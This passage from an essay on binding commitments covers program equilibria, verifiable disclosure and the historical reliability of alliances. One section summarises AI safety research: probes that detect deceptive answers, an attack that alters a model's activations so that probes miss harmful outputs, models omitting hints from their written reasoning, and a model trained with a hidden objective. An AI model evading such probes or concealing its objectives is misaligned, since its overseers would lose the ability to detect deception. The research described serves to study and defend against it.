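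| B's program | What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Both keep their promises | 40 | 40 |
| Always break | Both break their promises | 20 | 20 |
| Always keep | A breaks, B keeps | 60 | 0 |
| Match, written in different words | Both break their promises | 20 | 20 |

B can do no better than submit Match, and by the same reasoning neither can A. So even though they play only once, cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. But two programs that always break their promises are also in equilibrium, because a party facing such a program gains nothing by keeping its word.

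The last row of the table shows that Match is fragile. If A's and B's engineers wrote the same rule with different spacing, neither program would cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) found a more robust rule. With a small probability, the program cooperates without checking the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other until one simulation happens to cooperate without checking. Each earlier simulation then copies that cooperation, and so do the programs themselves. If the small probability is 5 per cent, a program that always breaks its promise averages 22 against this rule, compared with 40 for cooperating.

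The chain has to end somewhere because programs that respond to each other can otherwise never settle on an outcome. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma if one player promises to match the other's choice and the other promises to do the opposite.

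Kalai and colleagues avoid it by letting each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, but not on its eventual action. For example, each spouse in a divorce might hire either a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's type, so every pairing has a definite result. Whatever one spouse does, the other can do no better than hire a flexible lawyer, and both end up cooperating. Each can also act without a lawyer.

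Kalai and colleagues use this model to prove a commitment folk theorem for two-player games with no private information. Every such game has a set of voluntary commitment devices that can sustain, as an equilibrium, any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the dilemma above, that minimum is 20.

Some of these outcomes require a lottery. Suppose two firms can each enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, but if both enter, each earns only 1. No fixed pair of choices gives both firms more than 1, but a fair draw to decide which firm enters gives each an average of 5. The devices can run the draw without a trusted outsider. Each side contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two and keep the fractional part. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the result.

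The theorem allows many outcomes because the same construction works for all of them. A and B each bring a device that plays its part in an agreed outcome if the other device matches, and punishes the other side otherwise. They could agree on 40 each, or even on the wasteful outcome of 20 each. They could also agree on an even lottery between both keeping their promises and A alone breaking its promise, which gives A an average of 50 and B 20. B cannot gain by bringing a different device, because A's device would then break A's promise and leave B with at most 20.

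The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the parties will choose. If A brings the device for 50 and 20 while B brings the one for 40 and 40, the devices do not match and both sides get 20. A and B therefore still face a bargaining problem under perfect transparency, and each has a motive to fix its own device first.

The theorem also protects an alliance less than it appears to. An equilibrium rules out gains only for a player who departs alone, but the trouble between A, B and C came from pairs, and the core is still empty. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the result to any number of players, but the punishment that supports each equilibrium targets a single deviator. Suppose the three powers bring devices that divide the 100 equally. If C alone brings a different device, A and B can take the prize and leave C with nothing. But if A and B both bring devices that exclude C, they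 get 44 each instead of 33⅓, and C cannot punish them by itself.

All these models assume that the program a party shows is the program that will act, and that its owner cannot replace it afterwards. They therefore assume the commitment that A and B were looking for. But they do show that if parties could already commit, transparency could let each side make its promise depend on the other's, so neither would have to go first and risk betrayal.

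### Secrets shared on conditions

Transparency could also help with Fearon's other explanation for war, that states have private information about their strength. Suppose A and C dispute something worth 100, and war costs each of them 10. C has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it is weak and a 70 per cent chance if it is strong, so war is worth 20 to a weak C and 60 to a strong one. A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that C is weak.

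If A offers 20, a weak C accepts and A keeps 80. A strong C fights, which leaves A with 20 on average. The offer is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 to A. An offer of 60 would avoid war but leave A with 40. So A makes the low offer, and one time in ten this leads to a war that destroys 20.

A strong C may refuse to invite inspectors even to prevent this, as an example adapted by DiGiovanni and Clifton shows. C has a weak point at one of two sites, and inspectors who measure C's strength will also discover which. A would not risk a surprise attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. But A would attack if it knew the site, so C keeps inspectors out even though they could confirm its strength.

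DiGiovanni and Clifton propose devices that control both what a party reveals and how it acts. C's device would open C's bases to inspection only if A's device had already committed A to a fair settlement and to not exploiting the weak point. A and C could then agree on 32 for A and 68 for C, which both prefer to war. If A used any other device, C's device would reveal nothing and punish A.

With such devices, the parties can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their secrets. These outcomes include the efficient ones, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Earlier theorems did not let players verify secrets, so they had to exclude any agreement under which somebody would gain by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove that restriction because a device can check the information it receives.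 They present the result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and the parties must still choose among many equilibria.

### How well anyone can read a mind

People are poor at detecting lies unaided. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

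The polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweating, does better, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. The US National Research Council illustrated this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees, while one strict enough to flag only about 40 innocent employees would miss eight of the spies.

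People can still deliberately evade detection by brain scans. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to detect whether people were concealing something. It worked on every participant at first, but accuracy fell to 33 per cent after the researchers taught them to make tiny, hidden finger and toe movements at chosen moments.

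These methods are meant to detect lies, so a ruler who sincerely intends to stay loyal but later changes would pass them. In a few experiments, researchers have tried to read intentions directly. John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2007) asked people to decide secretly whether they would add or subtract two numbers, and identified the choice from fMRI scans with up to 71 per cent accuracy. The participants carried out their intentions within seconds and had no reason to hide them.

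Researchers have made faster progress in decoding words. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues used electrodes implanted in the brains of people with severe paralysis to decode sentences the participants imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got about a quarter of the words wrong for the best participant and about half for the worst. This could restore speech to people who have lost it, but it would not test a ruler's loyalty, because a disloyal ruler could silently recite a loyal sentence. The method also requires surgery and a participant who cooperates while researchers train the decoder.

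AI systems are in some ways easier to examine. Inspectors with full access can record every internal value, run the same system thousands of times and test it in invented situations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to recognise dishonest answers. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged this too weak to be a robust defence.

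Such probes warrant some caution because models can evade them. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could alter a model's internal activity so that probes that had caught every harmful response caught none, while the model mostly kept producing those responses. A's inspectors would have to expect the same from B, since B would have the motive and the access to train its system against known probes.

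The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is also an incomplete guide. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. The teams knew there was a hidden objective to find, whereas A would have to establish that B's system had none.

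It is unclear whether more capable AI systems will be easier or harder to read. Leskelä suggests in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that independently trained systems might understand each other less well than people understand each other, because humans share an evolutionary history and evolved to coordinate. More intelligence may not make up for this difference. People have far more neurons than a salamander, but nobody could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain. Leskelä also considers the more hopeful possibility that early systems will be opaque but later ones will redesign themselves to be readable because others reward them for it.

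Leskelä also raises the possibility of an arbitrator, a system with much more computing power than any of the parties, which would examine each of them and report whether its promises were sincere. The parties could build it together, and it would not need any power to punish. However, it would have to grow as they did, and it might use more resources than the agreements it made possible were worth. It would probably rely partly on each party's history and on small inconsistencies in that party's behaviour, as a human judge would.

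### A promise that must last for centuries

A small error rate that would be acceptable for one agreement can ruin a permanent one. Suppose B has a new government every five years and A scans each one before it takes office, which makes 60 scans over 300 years. Suppose also that at every change, someone who means to defect to C seeks power. B chooses someone else whenever the scan catches them, but the alliance ends the first time one passes.

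With a false-pass rate of 1 per cent, the alliance's chance of surviving all 60 changes is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. With a rate of 5 per cent, it is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill's probe missed deceptive answers at these rates, and the model it tested was not trying to evade it. For the alliance to have a 95 per cent chance of surviving three centuries, the scan could pass at most about one would-be defector in 1,200. If B also had to scan A's governments and the same dangers applied, a false-pass rate of 1 per cent would give the alliance a 30 per cent chance of surviving.

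The alliance's chance of surviving depends heavily on how often somebody wants to defect. If a would-be defector appeared at only one change in ten and the false-pass rate were 1 per cent, the alliance would have a 94 per cent chance of surviving. Would-be defectors would be more likely to be that rare if B's people had come to value the alliance for its own sake than if C kept making attractive offers.

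The calculation also treats every scan as an independent trial, which is probably too generous. Anyone who found a way to fool the scanner could teach it to others, and C would have centuries to fund the search for one. A could make the scan stricter, but it would then reject loyal governments more often. Even if it wrongly failed only 1 per cent of them, there would be a 45 per cent chance of at least one false accusation in 60 scans, and A might abandon or attack a partner that had never meant to leave.

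## What holds alliances together when promises do not bind

States have always made alliances without scanners, treaty bots or deposits, and some have lasted for generations. Judging what permanent commitment would change requires knowing how well these alliances hold and why. This matters to outsiders as well as allies, because the inability to make binding promises sometimes protects a power that everyone else would like to destroy.

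### Why the weaker partner refuses

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study groups whose members cannot make binding promises, such as a dictator's inner circle. Each member has some power, and any set of members with more than half the group's total can eliminate the rest for good. The survivors share the group's resources, but nothing prevents them from turning on one another.

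Suppose three powers, X, Y and Z, have strengths 3, 4 and 5. Any two together are stronger than the third, so Y and Z could eliminate X. But Z would then be stronger than Y and could eliminate Y too. Y foresees this, so it refuses to attack X. X has the same reason to refuse an alliance with either of the others. In every possible pair, the weaker member would be eliminated next, so nobody attacks and all three survive.

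If the survivors divide 100 in proportion to their strength, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Survivors | X (strength 3) | Y (strength 4) | Z (strength 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 25 | 33 | 42 |
| X and Y | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| X and Z | 37.5 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Y and Z | 0 | 44 | 56 |

Suppose the powers could make binding agreements. Any pair would gain by promising never to attack each other and then eliminating the third. X and Y would each get more by joining with each other than with Z, so they would probably sign. They would then eliminate Z, the strongest of the three, which gets the largest share when nobody can commit.

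Acemoglu and colleagues give a general rule that a coalition is self-enforcing if no part of it is both strong enough to eliminate the rest and self-enforcing itself. The rule is applied to the smallest coalitions first. A single power is always self-enforcing, but two unequal powers never are, because the stronger can eliminate the weaker. Three powers are self-enforcing unless one outweighs the other two combined. If all members are of nearly equal strength, groups of four, five and six are unstable because three members can eliminate the rest and then form a stable group. A group of seven is stable because three members no longer have a majority, and no group of four, five or six would hold together afterwards. The stable sizes for nearly equal members are therefore 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

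The rule can also work against a strong power. If a fourth power, W, with strength 10 were added to X, Y and Z, it would be stronger than any two of them combined. None of them would join W in an attack, since W could eliminate its partners afterwards. X, Y and Z have a combined strength of 12, so they could eliminate W and still be safe from one another.

This protection is easily lost. If Z's strength grew from 5 to 8, Z could eliminate both the others. Exact equality also removes the protection, because two equally strong powers cannot eliminate each other and can safely combine against a third. A, B and C are equally strong in the original example, so A and B have no reason to fear leaving C with nothing. The model also assumes that elimination is certain and happens without losses. If Z would suffer heavy losses in conquering Y, it might leave Y alone, and Y might then take the risk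 of helping Z against X.

### Freedom to change sides

Balance-of-power theory starts from the idea that states wanting to survive will combine against any state that threatens to dominate them, so they have to be free to change partners. The political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook worked out a precise version in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986). They treat power as a resource that states can hand over or seize, and assume that a state with more than half the total can conquer everyone else.

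Suppose X, Y and Z hold 3, 4 and 5 units, so that any power with more than 6 could defeat the other two together. Y and Z threaten to divide X's territory. Y would never let Z exceed 6, so Z can gain at most 1 unit from the attack. X can offer Z that unit immediately in return for peace. If Z accepts, X loses a third of its resources but survives, and the three powers hold 2, 4 and 6. X and Y together then match Z, so neither side can defeat the other.

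X's offer works only because Z is free to accept it. If Y and Z had already signed a binding agreement to take X's territory and hold 6 units each, no offer from X would change Z's mind.

A state also needs to be worth having as an ally. Suppose four states have strengths 1, 4, 4 and 4, and a coalition needs more than half the total, 6.5, to win. Any two large states can win without the small one, and a single large state cannot win even with its help. Niou and Ordeshook call such a small state inessential, and conclude that essential states survive while inessential ones may not. The partitions of Poland look like an example. Russia and Prussia took parts of the country in 1772, 1793 and 1795, Austria joined them in 1772 and 1795, and no other great power found it worthwhile to stop them.

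R. Harrison Wagner reached compatible results in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), using a model in which states choose when to fight and whom to support. Wagner found that systems with two to five states can all be stable, and that three-state systems are the most stable.

In both theories, stability means that every state survives, even if borders move and alliances end. States protect themselves by changing alliances often, so a technology that prevented these changes would also remove that protection. The theories also require states to judge one another's strength accurately and to change sides in time. A government attached to its partner by religion or ideology may wait too long.

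### The threat of being left out next time

When betrayal does not destroy anyone, allies may stay together because they expect to deal with one another again. Ali and Liu (2019) illustrate this in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* with three students, Ann, Bella and Carol, who must decide which two of them will share a room. Each would rather have a roommate than live alone, but no two are each other's first choice.

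| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella's payoff | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol's payoff | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they choose only once, no pair is stable. When Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both rather share with each other. Suppose instead that they choose again every month, and everyone expects that if Bella leaves Ann for Carol, then from the next month Ann and Carol will share and Bella will live alone. Bella gains 1 in the first month and loses 1 in every later month.

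Whether this deters Bella depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff next month. Bella stays if

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 ≤ 2,

which is true when δ is at least 1/2. The threat is believable because Carol prefers Ann to Bella, and because a similar threat keeps Ann and Carol together afterwards.

The same reasoning could have stopped the cycle between A, B and C without a binding agreement. Suppose everyone expects any power that accepts an offer to change sides to be left out from the next year on, while the other two ally and take 44 each. C can offer B at most 88 for one year, after which B gets nothing. B does at least as well by staying if (1 − δ) × 88 ≤ 44, which again requires δ to be at least 1/2. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, δ is about 0.95, so B has no reason to leave. The threat of being left out could also support an equal three-way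 division of 33⅓ each if δ were at least 0.62, which would save the 12 a year that a pair spends on guards.

But many outcomes are possible in this way, as with the programs that read each other. The powers might settle on the three-way division or on any of the three pairs. They would also have to agree on whom to punish, and for what.

Secret payments can undo the arrangement. If B changes sides, B and C take 88 in the first year, and C then earns 44 a year as A's new ally. If B stays loyal, B earns 44 a year and C earns nothing. Switching therefore makes B and C together better off by 44 in the first year and no worse off later, so C can pay B enough in advance to cover all of B's future losses. If A could see the payment, it could respond by allying with B and leaving C out, and C would never recover its money. If A cannot see the payment, it punishes B by allying with C, the power that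 made the payment. Ali and Liu prove in general that a coalition whose members can pay each other secretly behaves like a single agent, which others cannot split by punishing one member. In their model of a labour market, secret wages reduce the sustainable outcomes to the core, and the core is empty for A, B and C.

States have offered territory to draw a member away from a rival alliance. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but stayed neutral when war began in 1914. In April 1915, Britain, France and Russia secretly promised it Austrian territory in the Treaty of London, and Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary the following month. The terms stayed secret until the Bolsheviks published them in 1917.

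The threat of exclusion also works only if the victim survives to carry it out. It cannot protect X from Y and Z, because once X is gone, nobody is left to ally with against the one who broke the peace. Fearon's gunslingers face the same problem.

### Alliances in the laboratory

The economists Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath used experiments to test whether allies who must later divide what they win behave as these models predict. In theory, the prospect of a quarrel should weaken an alliance before it has won anything. Suppose two allies win a prize worth 100. If they share it equally, each gets 50. If they fight over it, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending on the fight, each does best to spend 25 and ends up with 50 − 25 = 25 on average. Victory over the enemy is then worth only half as much to each, so each has less reason to work for it.

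In an experiment reported in *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), allies competed against an outside enemy, and those who won might then have to compete with each other over the spoils. Once the alliance broke up, former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did. An earlier version of the paper reports that before victory, however, allies relied on each other's efforts far less than theory predicts for purely selfish players, even though they could not communicate and would not meet again. The Max Planck Society, in *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, compared the loss of solidarity after victory to that between the United States and the Soviet Union, which became adversaries soon after they defeated Nazi Germany.

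A companion experiment, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013), let victorious allies choose whether to share the prize peacefully. They fought each other more often when peaceful sharing would have given one of them more than the other. They also expected this, and their alliances did worse against the enemy as a result. Allies in some groups could declare beforehand that they would not attack each other, but these non-binding declarations did not make peaceful sharing more likely.

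That is the most direct laboratory evidence on the value of a bare promise between allies, and it is discouraging. But these participants faced a single conflict with a definite end, so nobody could reward or punish them later.

In repeated bargaining, talk seems to help coalitions last. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2017), in *Durable coalitions and communication*, had small committees repeatedly divide 60 tokens by majority vote. If a proposal failed, the previous division stayed in force. A coalition could therefore last by supporting the same division from one round to the next, but its members could abandon it whenever somebody made a better proposal. The experimenters classed a division as universal if every member received at least 10 tokens, dictatorial if one member received at least 50, and majoritarian otherwise.

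Some committees could not communicate, some could exchange public messages, and some could exchange private ones. Coalitions formed more often and lasted longer with either kind of communication, although nobody could enforce a promise. Public messages led to more divisions that gave every member a share, while private messages led to more that gave shares only to a majority. This partly fits the theory of secret payments, because in both, privacy helps some members combine against the rest. But the private coalitions also lasted longer than those formed without any communication, so privacy was not purely destabilizing.

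These games involve modest sums and players with no military power, so they provide little evidence about how long a real alliance would last. The historical record is the best evidence for that.

### How often allies keep their word

Early studies found that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. Most of those studies counted an alliance as broken whenever an ally stayed out of a war. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties to find out what the allies had promised. Many had promised to help only against a named enemy or in a particular region, and others only to consult each other or stay neutral. After accounting for these limits, Leeds and colleagues found that allies kept their commitments 74.5 per cent of the time in wars between 1816 and 1945.

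Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that allies honoured only 50 per cent of their commitments. They used the same basic rules for deciding whether an ally had kept its promise, so most of the difference comes from the later wars. The rate was 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards.

The fall is especially large for defence pacts, in which states promise to help an ally that is attacked. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, counts 59 tests of such pacts between 1816 and 1944 and 43 between 1945 and 2003. The report's success rates imply that allies kept their promise in about 36 of the earlier cases and 6 of the later ones.

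Storm doubts that modern alliances are this unreliable. One reason is that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data include only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths in a year, which have become less common. Before 1945, 53 per cent of defence alliances were tested by such a war at some point, compared with 19 per cent afterwards. The data also exclude the one time NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attacker was not a state.

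The alliances that are tested are also unlikely to be typical, since an enemy will avoid attacking a state whose allies are sure to help it. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are completely reliable and 20 are worthless. If enemies attack 5 per cent of the reliable ones and half of the worthless ones, they will attack 4 reliable alliances and 10 worthless ones. Allies will keep their promise in only 4 of the 14 wars, or 29 per cent, although 80 per cent of the alliances are reliable.

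Storm also objects to how the studies measure help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as taking part in a war only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when Communist China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government, the United States escorted Taiwan's supply ships and gave its air force new missiles. China did not take the islands. The data nevertheless count this as a broken commitment.

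Even the wording of a treaty may leave room for doubt. In most of its bilateral defence treaties, the United States promises to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", without specifying how or when. Promises can also conflict. The United States had undertaken to defend both El Salvador and Honduras, so it could not have kept both commitments when the two countries fought each other in the Football War of 1969. Storm counts these as two of only five tests of American defence commitments between 1945 and 2003.

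The newest estimate is more favourable. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) used updated data and several sets of definitions in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* and concluded that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars activated over two centuries. They too found lower reliability after the Second World War, mainly among alliances with more than two members, but trace the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

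When an alliance comes under attack, the best single estimate is probably that allies keep their promises about two-thirds of the time. The rate for all alliances could well be higher, if reliable alliances deter attacks. States often fight for their allies without any device to compel them, but they break their promises often enough that a prudent ally must plan for it.

### Why alliances end

Most alliances end without facing such a test. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) traced what happened to 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989.

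| How the alliance ended | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| One side broke it | 105 | 8.8 |
| Both sides replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| It reached its agreed end | 47 | 7.9 |
| An outside power took away a member's independence | 33 | 11.2 |
| Still in force in 2001, or renewed on the same main terms | 44 | – |

The 260 alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average. This average understates how long alliances last because it leaves out those that were still running. A short alliance is not necessarily unreliable, since the alliances that reached their agreed end had the shortest lives.

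Binding agreements would have prevented the 105 violations but allowed the 75 renegotiations, because both sides consented to those. Irrevocable agreements would have prevented both, and so would have kept many alliances going on terms that neither member still wanted. A commitment between the two allies would have saved the 33 alliances that ended when a member lost its independence only if it had made the allies strong enough to prevent that loss.

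Leeds and Savun then asked why states end alliances early, by breaking or renegotiating them. They expected the cause to be a change since the allies signed, because states presumably do not form alliances that are worthless to them from the start. The results support this. If either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10 per cent, the risk that the alliance would end early in any given year was 88 per cent higher. A significant change in either member's political institutions raised the risk by 53 per cent. A large fall in the threat from other states raised it by 62 per cent, though this result depended on how large a fall they required.

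When a member formed a new alliance with an outsider, the risk rose by 226 per cent. This looks like the offer that C makes to B, but Leeds and Savun warn that the figure is probably misleading, since some states look for a new partner because they have already decided to leave the old one.

Other features made states less likely to break their promises. The risk of violation was 59 per cent lower when a major power allied with a minor one, perhaps because each gave the other something different. It was 62 per cent lower when the allies had also agreed to cooperate on other matters, such as trade or the settlement of a border. A state that breaks such an agreement stands to lose that cooperation as well as military help, which gives it more reason to comply.

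Formal ratification made no clear difference to the risk of violation. Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were about twice as likely to end in violation, although Leeds and Savun had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some ambitious schemes collapse in disputes over how to carry them out. In 1980, for example, Syria and Libya agreed to integrate their armed forces completely, but the plan soon failed. States that trust each other may choose different clauses from states that do not, so none of these figures proves that adding a clause to a treaty will make it last.

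Leeds and Savun also found that alliances between democracies were 55 per cent less likely to end in violation than alliances between non-democracies. Mark Nieman and Douglas Gibler dispute the usual explanation in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, an essay for the research institute IGCC. They argue that reliability depends on a state's strategic situation and its opportunities to break its promises, not on its domestic institutions.

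An alliance may also be meant to keep peace between its own members. Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007), in *Allying for Peace*, examined all pairs of allied states from 1815 to 2001 and measured how long they went without serious military conflict with each other. Peace lasted longer when the allies had promised not to attack each other or to settle disputes peacefully, or when they coordinated their armed forces. Close military coordination may therefore be associated with more broken alliances but fewer wars between allies. Peace was shorter when allies had created a permanent organisation, even one meant to arbitrate their disputes. The organisation need not be the cause, because allies who expect trouble may be the most likely to set up an arbitrator.

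### Abandonment and entrapment

States sometimes prefer a looser alliance to a firmer one, and Glenn Snyder explained why in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). An ally fears abandonment, in which its partner leaves, joins the enemy or fails to help in a crisis. It also fears entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a war over something that matters only to the partner. What a state does to reduce one fear usually increases the other. If A promises B unconditional support, B is less likely to look for another ally but more likely to pick a fight.

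Suppose B and C dispute something worth 30 to B and nothing to A, and each participant in a war would lose 10. Alone, B has a 30 per cent chance of winning. War is then worth 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1 to B, so B gives way. With A's help, B's chance rises to 80 per cent and war is worth 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 14, so B fights. A loses 10 and gains nothing. If A could stay out, B would have to get A's agreement first.

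A permanent binding alliance would end the fear of abandonment but could make entrapment much worse. The allies could try to solve this by excluding wars that one of them provokes, but somebody would have to decide who provoked a war. Italy justified its neutrality in 1914 by saying that its alliance was defensive and that Austria-Hungary was the aggressor, but its allies did not accept this.

Snyder argued that the number of great powers affects whether allies worry more about being abandoned or about being drawn into a partner's war. Where there are several great powers, each can find other partners, so abandonment is a serious danger and allies may support each other even in reckless policies. In 1914, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it feared losing its only dependable ally among the great powers. During the Cold War, neither superpower could safely abandon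 its main allies, and those allies had no other protector to rely on. They worried more about being drawn into a superpower's war than about being abandoned.

Abandonment can leave a state worse off than if it had never had an ally. As *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) points out, states often spend less on their own forces because they count on an ally's. If the ally then fails to appear, the state has to fight with a smaller army than it would have built had it expected to be alone.

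States therefore try to write treaties that are firm enough to reassure a partner but loose enough to keep them out of its quarrels. In the dissertation *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo studies how precisely states word their obligations and how closely they integrate their forces, which are two of the ways they do this. President Eisenhower, whose government signed more than a third of America's post-war defence alliances, took particular care to avoid restrictive commitments. Storm gives this as one reason the American treaties are so vague.

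### Exit clauses and perpetual treaties

Most states also limit how long they are committed. In Leeds and Savun's data, 70 per cent of alliances either had a fixed term or set out conditions for ending them. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 agreements on security, economics, the environment and human rights, and found that a majority include a withdrawal clause and many also have a fixed duration.

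Koremenos explains these clauses as a response to uncertainty. A state that does not know how much an agreement will be worth in twenty years may refuse a permanent one but accept a ten-year one with a chance to renegotiate. On this view, the option to leave helps to create agreements. Consistent with this, Leeds and Savun found that alliances with a fixed term or set conditions for ending were 168 per cent more likely to end in renegotiation in any given year, and no more likely to end in violation.

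Neither NATO's founding treaty nor the American treaty with Taiwan counts as a binding agreement by the definitions used here, because any signatory could legally leave on its own. Since 1969, any NATO member has been able to leave one year after giving notice. The treaty with Taiwan had no end date, but either side could end it with a year's notice. The United States gave notice when it recognised the government in Beijing, and the treaty lapsed at the start of 1980.

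Rulers have also signed treaties they declared perpetual. The following examples are well known and are not a representative sample. Most promise only peace, and such a promise is easier to keep than a promise to fight for somebody else.

| Treaty | Parties | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eternal Peace, 532 | Eastern Roman Empire and Persia | Persia invaded in 540 |
| Perpetual Peace, 1502 | England and Scotland | Scotland invaded in 1513 |
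| Perpetual Peace, 1516 | France and the Swiss Confederation | France invaded in 1798 |
| Eternal Peace, 1686 | Russia and Poland–Lithuania | Russia joined in partitioning Poland–Lithuania in 1772 |
| Eternal Friendship, 1940 | Hungary and Yugoslavia | Hungary joined the German invasion four months later |

The Pope was to enforce the treaty of 1502 by excommunicating whichever king broke it. But Scotland also had an old alliance with France. When Henry VIII of England attacked France, James IV of Scotland had to fail one of his partners, and he invaded England. The Church excommunicated him, and he died at the Battle of Flodden. Excommunication was a severe penalty for a believer, and both sides had accepted it in advance, but the threat did not deter James.

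The alliance between England and Portugal is the usual example of a perpetual alliance that survived. The two countries allied in 1373 and promised each other perpetual friendship and help in the Treaty of Windsor of 1386. Both governments still regard the alliance as in force.

The alliance between England and Portugal has not been constant. In 1580, Philip II of Spain also became king of Portugal. The Spanish Armada sailed against England from Lisbon in 1588, and an English fleet attacked Lisbon the following year. The alliance revived after Portugal regained its independence in 1640. In 1890, Britain threatened Portugal to make it withdraw from land in southern Africa that both countries claimed, and in 1898 Britain and Germany secretly agreed how they would divide Portugal's colonies if Portugal could not pay its debts.

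At other times the alliance mattered a great deal. British troops helped drive Napoleon's armies out of Portugal. In 1943, Churchill invoked the treaty of 1373 to obtain bases in the Azores, and Portugal granted them while remaining officially neutral. But when India seized the Portuguese territory of Goa in 1961, Britain would not fight a fellow member of the Commonwealth.

The alliance between Portugal and England seems to have lasted because it usually suited both sides. Portugal wanted protection from a larger neighbour, and England wanted harbours and trade. They shared no border in Europe to dispute. One was also usually much stronger than the other, and Leeds and Savun found that alliances between unequal powers are less likely to be violated. Both governments also overlooked long periods when the other did not act as an ally.

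## Whether binding agreements would freeze alliances

Nothing could stop a government from leaving these historical alliances, so they cannot show whether truly binding alliances would stop changing. In the example of the three powers, a binding alliance would still change, but its founders would keep almost everything they had won.

### Admitting the outsider

Suppose A and B have signed a binding pact that gives them 44 each, so C can no longer win B over with a better offer. A and B still spend 12 a year guarding the prize against C. All three could gain if C signed a binding treaty to leave the prize alone in return for a share of it. If they divide the saved 12 equally, A and B get 48 each and C gets 4.

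| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B bound, C outside | 44 | 44 | 0 | 88 |
| C admitted later, saving shared equally | 48 | 48 | 4 | 100 |
| All three sign at the start on equal terms | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 100 |

C accepts because it would otherwise get nothing. It might hold out for more than 4, since A and B lose money while it refuses. But it cannot get more than 12, because neither A nor B will accept less than 44.

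Once the treaty is in force, the three powers earn the full 100. Any further gain for C would have to come out of A's or B's share, and each can veto that. The alliance now includes all three, but C will always earn a twelfth of what A earns. The pairing that caused this may have been brief. If C signs after a month, the guards will have cost A and B only 1 between them.

C's share depends on how much trouble it can cause. If it costs g a year to keep C out, A and B start with (100 − g)/2 each, and sharing the saving equally then gives each power g/3. The final shares are

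A and B: 50 − g/6 each

C: g/3.

If guarding the prize cost 30 instead of 12, C would get 10. C therefore has a reason to arm before it signs. After signing, C has bound itself not to fight, so arming gains it nothing unless the treaty provides for a new division.

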